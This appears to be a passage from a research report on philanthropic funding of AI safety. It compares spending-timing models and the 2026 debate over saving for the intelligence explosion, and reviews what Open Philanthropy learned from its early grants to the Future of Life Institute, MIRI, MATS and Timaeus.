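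*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model, with around 40 adjustable inputs. In it, a single funder buys research and influence over AI developers, both of which lose value over time. Each extra dollar spent in a year buys less than the one before, which favours spreading the spending out. The chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first as the funder becomes better prepared, then steeply, then slowly again. The best spending rate was at least 5% of capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Cook and Corlouer put the actual rate at 3% at most.

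| Median arrival of AGI | Best annual spending, Dickens | Best annual spending, Cook and Corlouer |
|---|---|---|
| About 2030 | 5% | 25–35% |
| 2040 | – | 8–18% |
| 2050 | 3% at its peak | 5–15% |

*Cook and Corlouer's figures are rough averages for 2022–2030, and depend on how hard it is to make AGI safe.*

The models differ most when AGI is close. One likely reason is that Dickens gives value to money left over after AGI, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. An earlier version of Dickens's model also gave no value to leftover money, and its best spending schedules were much faster.

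The 35% figure is less reliable than it looks. Cook reported spending "at least five minutes thinking about each" input, and sometimes only five. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was only 4% to 6% a year. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as available to the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Less money and slower growth would both lower the best rate in their model.

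Neither model includes learning where to give. Dickens's six inputs cover money, research needs and dates. Cook and Corlouer include an optional "fire alarm", a signal that AGI is about to arrive, but the funder gets it without spending anything, and it only helps with deciding when to spend. In both models the funder knows from the start how useful a dollar of research is on average, and can never learn from a small grant that one kind of research works and another does not. The models therefore leave out a reason to make grants for the sake of learning, and a reason to hold money back until the results are in.

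Their timelines are also outdated. In October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040, and Cook and Corlouer treated 2030 as the short case, which was then eight years away and is now about four. Donors in 2026 argue about how much to spend before the end of 2029, and Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility of transformative AI within the next few years. Dickens's 2050 is now later than what many people in this debate call a long timeline.

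### The dispute in 2026

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that funders trying to prevent an AI takeover should focus on timelines closer to 2035 rather than the shortest ones. Its paper *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If that happens by 2027, people who already know the field can do a lot, but a funder will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully, because new organisations and researchers need time to develop. By 2035, the funder's money will have grown and its understanding improved, and it may be able to use AI systems as researchers.

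Part of the argument is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Forethought's two estimates put the value of the future roughly 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. The researchers said they might have ranked the cases differently on another day. The comparison also leaves out how likely each case is. If a funder could reduce the risk equally in both, the 2027 case would only have to be about one and a half times as likely as the 2035 case to cancel the advantage.

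The value of giving to learn depends heavily on which scenario a funder plans for. A funder planning for 2035 can make a grant, study the results for three years and still have time to act on them, while one planning for 2027 has to rely on what it already knows.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, goes further. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation with Tom Davidson, he argued that philanthropists should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then. Organisations could also expand faster by using AI workers instead of hiring people, and funders could pay for AI workers to do neglected work such as defending against engineered diseases. MacAskill thinks money can still be useful after AGI, but that the case for waiting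 is much weaker for small donors.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replied to a draft by MacAskill on behalf of Manifund, a grantmaking platform. According to the reply, the draft estimated that a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund favoured 30% to 50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is about 9% to 15%.

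Carol N's main objection was that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow along with the patient donor's. Suppose a donor could provide half of all funding this year by giving $1 billion. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, $100 billion a year of other people's giving may have grown tenfold too. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of the total. This assumes that a donor's influence depends only on its share of funding, which is too simple if AI labour lets the field use far more money well. Still, the example shows why a high return alone doesn't justify waiting.

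The new money could be enormous. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion, and reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. How much of this will reach charities, and when, is uncertain. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought such estimates could be far too high or far too low. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that the money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and that smaller donors should give quickly in the meantime to start projects the largest funders will neglect.

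People disagree less about preparation. MacAskill would still spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on current opportunities, and thinks the best of them may be grants that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N thinks ordinary grants already do much of this, because they help new organisations get started and give funders "information and practice". Starting organisations and gaining experience both take calendar time. A foundation that has never given away more than a few million dollars a year will probably find it hard to give away billions well, even with excellent AI advisers.

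MacAskill worries that the whole case for saving might fail if philanthropists can learn to give at scale only through a series of real-world attempts. AI systems could read every grant report quickly, but they could not make a three-year project finish sooner. If a funder learns to give well from such projects, it needs to start some of them years before it plans to spend most of its money.

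## What the first AI safety grants taught their funder

Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety early, and it published its reasoning and some results for two of its first grantees in the field. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a competition for research grants, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did its own research. Open Philanthropy could learn from investigating each grant, making it and following it up, but the lessons improved its giving only if they changed a later decision.

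### The Future of Life Institute's competition

FLI, then a volunteer-run nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk afterward gave it $10 million for research. FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of this and had nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

Open Philanthropy helped choose the winners because it might contribute this money. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a major reason for considering the grant was the hope that FLI would involve a potential funder more closely. Howie Lempel, a programme officer, read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to recommend at least $1 million. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for sending 11 proposals to the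 second round. Ten went through, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants. Lempel helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, partly because FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years.

Open Philanthropy saw every proposal, but it could not rely on FLI to point out the weak ones. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI passed on an estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the estimate implied. FLI had to be candid to get the useful advice it wanted, but it was also raising money, which gave it a reason to make the competition look good. The prospect of a grant can discourage people from sharing bad news, even though it had encouraged Michael Clemens to propose projects.

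Open Philanthropy took part in the selection before its grant was final, and its staff learned about running a competition by talking to applicants. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing because that amount hardly justified the work of applying. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out, possibly for this reason. Open Philanthropy decided that in future competitions it would ask researchers in the field to check the application process and the messages to applicants beforehand.

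The follow-up came in April 2017, a year and a half into the projects. About eight of the 37 had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But Open Philanthropy was now less sure that all eight had depended on its money, since FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants.

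The six-out-of-eight figure relies on the grantees' own reports, and a project can go well without making AI any safer. Open Philanthropy had said in 2015 that it did not expect to judge the projects' success with confidence, because the main benefit would be the long-term growth of the field. Daniel Dewey, who supplied many of the judgments in the review, had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. He thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these ratings, because nobody at Open Philanthropy had evaluated the projects in depth.

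Most importantly, the grants made Open Philanthropy more concerned that researchers would relabel work they were going to do anyway as AI safety, without trying to solve any of the field's open problems. A funder is unlikely to discover this problem until somebody offers money, because researchers have little reason to relabel their work before then. But Musk's $6 million had already given them a reason, so Open Philanthropy could have learned much of this by studying the projects he paid for.

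The staff also concluded that prominent academics could influence government research funding more than the staff had expected. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had argued that a National Science Foundation call for proposals should include language similar to FLI's. A smaller lesson was that grantees could plan and hire more easily with multi-year grants than with the series of one-year grants FLI had issued.

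Lempel believed Open Philanthropy's part in the competition had been worth the money, but he was less confident it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it. That is a serious reservation for a funder whose staff time is scarcer than its money, and the example of the $100 million funder leaves out staff time.

It is hard to identify a later grant that changed because of this experience. Open Philanthropy later funded two of the winners separately, the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme SPARC, but the review does not attribute those decisions to the competition. Hiring Dewey may have mattered more, though he was already a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the 2015 decision.

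### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy had learned a good deal from MIRI before considering a grant to it. MIRI was founded in 2000 and had worked on AI risk for years when few others did. Karnofsky published a critique of it in 2012, and informal conversations with its staff later contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to investigate AI.

In 2016 the funder set out to judge MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, which used mathematics to study how a highly reliable AI system should reason. Much of the work was on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check, such as the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7.

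MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, to get a better idea of what additional researchers would contribute. Four of the results were written up, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Dewey and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

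The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems the work addressed was crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

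MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. This prediction suited MIRI, but if it was correct, the poor reviews were weak evidence of its progress either way. Open Philanthropy could not find a better test. It noticed that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

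Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. It thought there was a case for any amount between zero and $1.5 million, and picked one that would show support without a full endorsement. It gave something partly because its assessment might be wrong, and also because MIRI had been early in explaining how hard it might be to give AI systems the right values and MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

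The investigation led Open Philanthropy to reduce the grant by $1 million a year, but Open Philanthropy learned all of this before it made the grant. The $500,000 partly paid for MIRI's time, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for much more of that time as its own AI work grew. It planned an in-depth reassessment in two years, and said it was unlikely to renew its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

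### Why support for MIRI grew

Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than it had planned. Over four grants for general support, it committed about $14.6 million.

| Year | Grant | Length | Main reasons given for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong doubts about the research, but other benefits |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive outside review, and less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
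| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee's combined judgment |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee's combined judgment |

A review of MIRI's work on logical induction made the difference in 2017. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's research. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less.

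The first round of reviews may have been too harsh. MIRI (2016) agreed that most of the criticisms were reasonable but pointed out that two of the papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction. Still, MIRI had that result before it received the $500,000, and Open Philanthropy could have asked an expert to read it without making a grant.

Relying on one enthusiastic reviewer is also risky. Suppose ten experts read a result of no practical use, and each has an independent 10% chance of being very impressed by it. The chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Open Philanthropy was looking for a small chance of an enormous benefit, so one excellent researcher's enthusiasm may reasonably count for more than several lukewarm reviews. But a funder that follows this rule will seldom find grounds to stop funding a project, because most serious research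 impresses at least one capable researcher.

From 2019, a committee on support for effective altruism organisations set the amounts by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes the basic pros and cons as similar to those in earlier write-ups, and the 2020 write-up uses almost the same words. Neither mentions the in-depth reassessment planned for 2018. Counting the rest of the 2019 money, MIRI (2020) expected to receive $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of its budget. Four years earlier, Open Philanthropy had rejected a grant about a third as large because of doubts about the research, and it had not announced that those doubts were gone. The committee may have had good reasons that it did not publish, but the published record does not connect the increase to anything Open Philanthropy learned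 from its earlier grants.

By then the research was also harder to judge. MIRI had begun a new programme in 2017 and kept most of the work private. In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Nate Soares, its executive director, did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. A funder could learn from this to expect less from the programme, but not what to fund instead.

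The 2016 reviewers had assessed Agent Foundations, a different programme, so the failure does not prove that they were right. MIRI continued that work, and in 2020 it still counted some related theoretical research among its most interesting public results. In a later strategy update, MIRI wrote that the world's progress on aligning AI, including its own, had been small compared with what was needed. It was just as pessimistic about other researchers' approaches, so its judgment gives little support to Open Philanthropy's view that other kinds of research were more promising. MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023.

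The advisers' warning about deep learning looks more justified now. Deep learning has driven AI progress since 2016, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for transformative AI to arrive well before the 20 years are up. But the advisers reached their view by thinking about the research, which didn't require a grant to MIRI.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy drew a broad, discouraging conclusion from its early technical grants and let it hold back later spending for too long. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), its chief executive, reported that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and called that rate of spending "too slow". The reasons included difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the returns on past technical grants. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to see that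 AI progress was changing what such work could achieve.

The staff's disappointment may have been justified at first, but a lesson from old grants can go out of date while the funder is still acting on it. In the $100 million funder example, an unfavourable signal lowers the chance that the new field is good to about 10%. A good field yields three times as much as the known option, so the new field becomes the better choice once that chance is above one in three. If *c* is the probability that a bad field has since become good, the chance that the field is good now is 0.097 + 0.903*c*, which is above one in three when *c* is above about 26%. A funder that holds back for years after a disappointment could easily miss a change with that probability.

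Spending rose sharply after Berger's assessment. Open Philanthropy had already put a new team in charge of technical AI safety and invited proposals for at least $40 million of research. It made more than 200 technical grants in 2025. This is the clearest change in allocation to accompany any of these retrospective assessments. But the main new information came from AI progress rather than from grants, and Berger did not explain how the staff had measured the returns on earlier grants.

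A year later, Coefficient Giving was much more positive about its early AI work. Its leading example was a 2019 grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 at a time, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure does not show how many would have entered the field anyway, and a programme that accepts 4–7% of applicants can choose people who are already committed.

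The letter picks out successes from a summary that staff compiled for the organisation's name change. It acknowledges that many of the most important grantees did not look exceptional at first. This is a good argument for making many small grants and increasing the ones that go well. It also suggests that staff could not have identified these grantees in advance, however carefully they investigated.

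In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger contrasted grants to well-studied global health programmes, where a funder can see results and adjust, with grants to reduce global catastrophic risks. He argued that the potential benefits of the catastrophic risk grants could more than make up for the lack of learning, which is a coherent reason to make them but almost the opposite of giving to learn.

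A funder can sometimes learn without waiting for a grant's results. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes an essay contest for work that would influence Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk. The top prize went to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged the funder's thinking. Open Philanthropy also deliberately funded grantees who disagreed about the risks and what to do about them. This may partly remedy the echo chamber that Karnofsky worried about, though a funder can hear a good objection without changing where its money goes.

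Manifund, which gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute as they see fit, has also reviewed some of its AI safety grants. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson discussed three successful examples and called the opinions in it "low-confidence hot takes". In 2023, four of the experts gave a total of $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. The grants were meant to test whether this was a viable approach to making AI safe, so they are an unusually clear case of giving to learn. Richardson concluded that the approach was worth pursuing, based largely on later papers and the support of respected researchers, but did not feel well placed to judge its chances of success.

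Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* adds that Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that a few successes like this can prove the value of its programme, which is true if one grant does enough good to justify all the others. But Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other funding, in which case Manifund's contribution was to get it started several months sooner. A funder also can't learn what distinguishes good grants from bad ones by studying only the good ones. People close to a grant can disagree about it, too. Neel Nanda, one of two experts who together gave $9,000 towards a survey of AI safety research, was less impressed with that grant than Richardson was.

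A more informative review would compare results with what the funder expected when it made the grants, as GiveWell's lookbacks do. Coefficient Giving could do this because its staff make and track predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve. Even so, a grant's effect on the safety of AI may take decades to appear.
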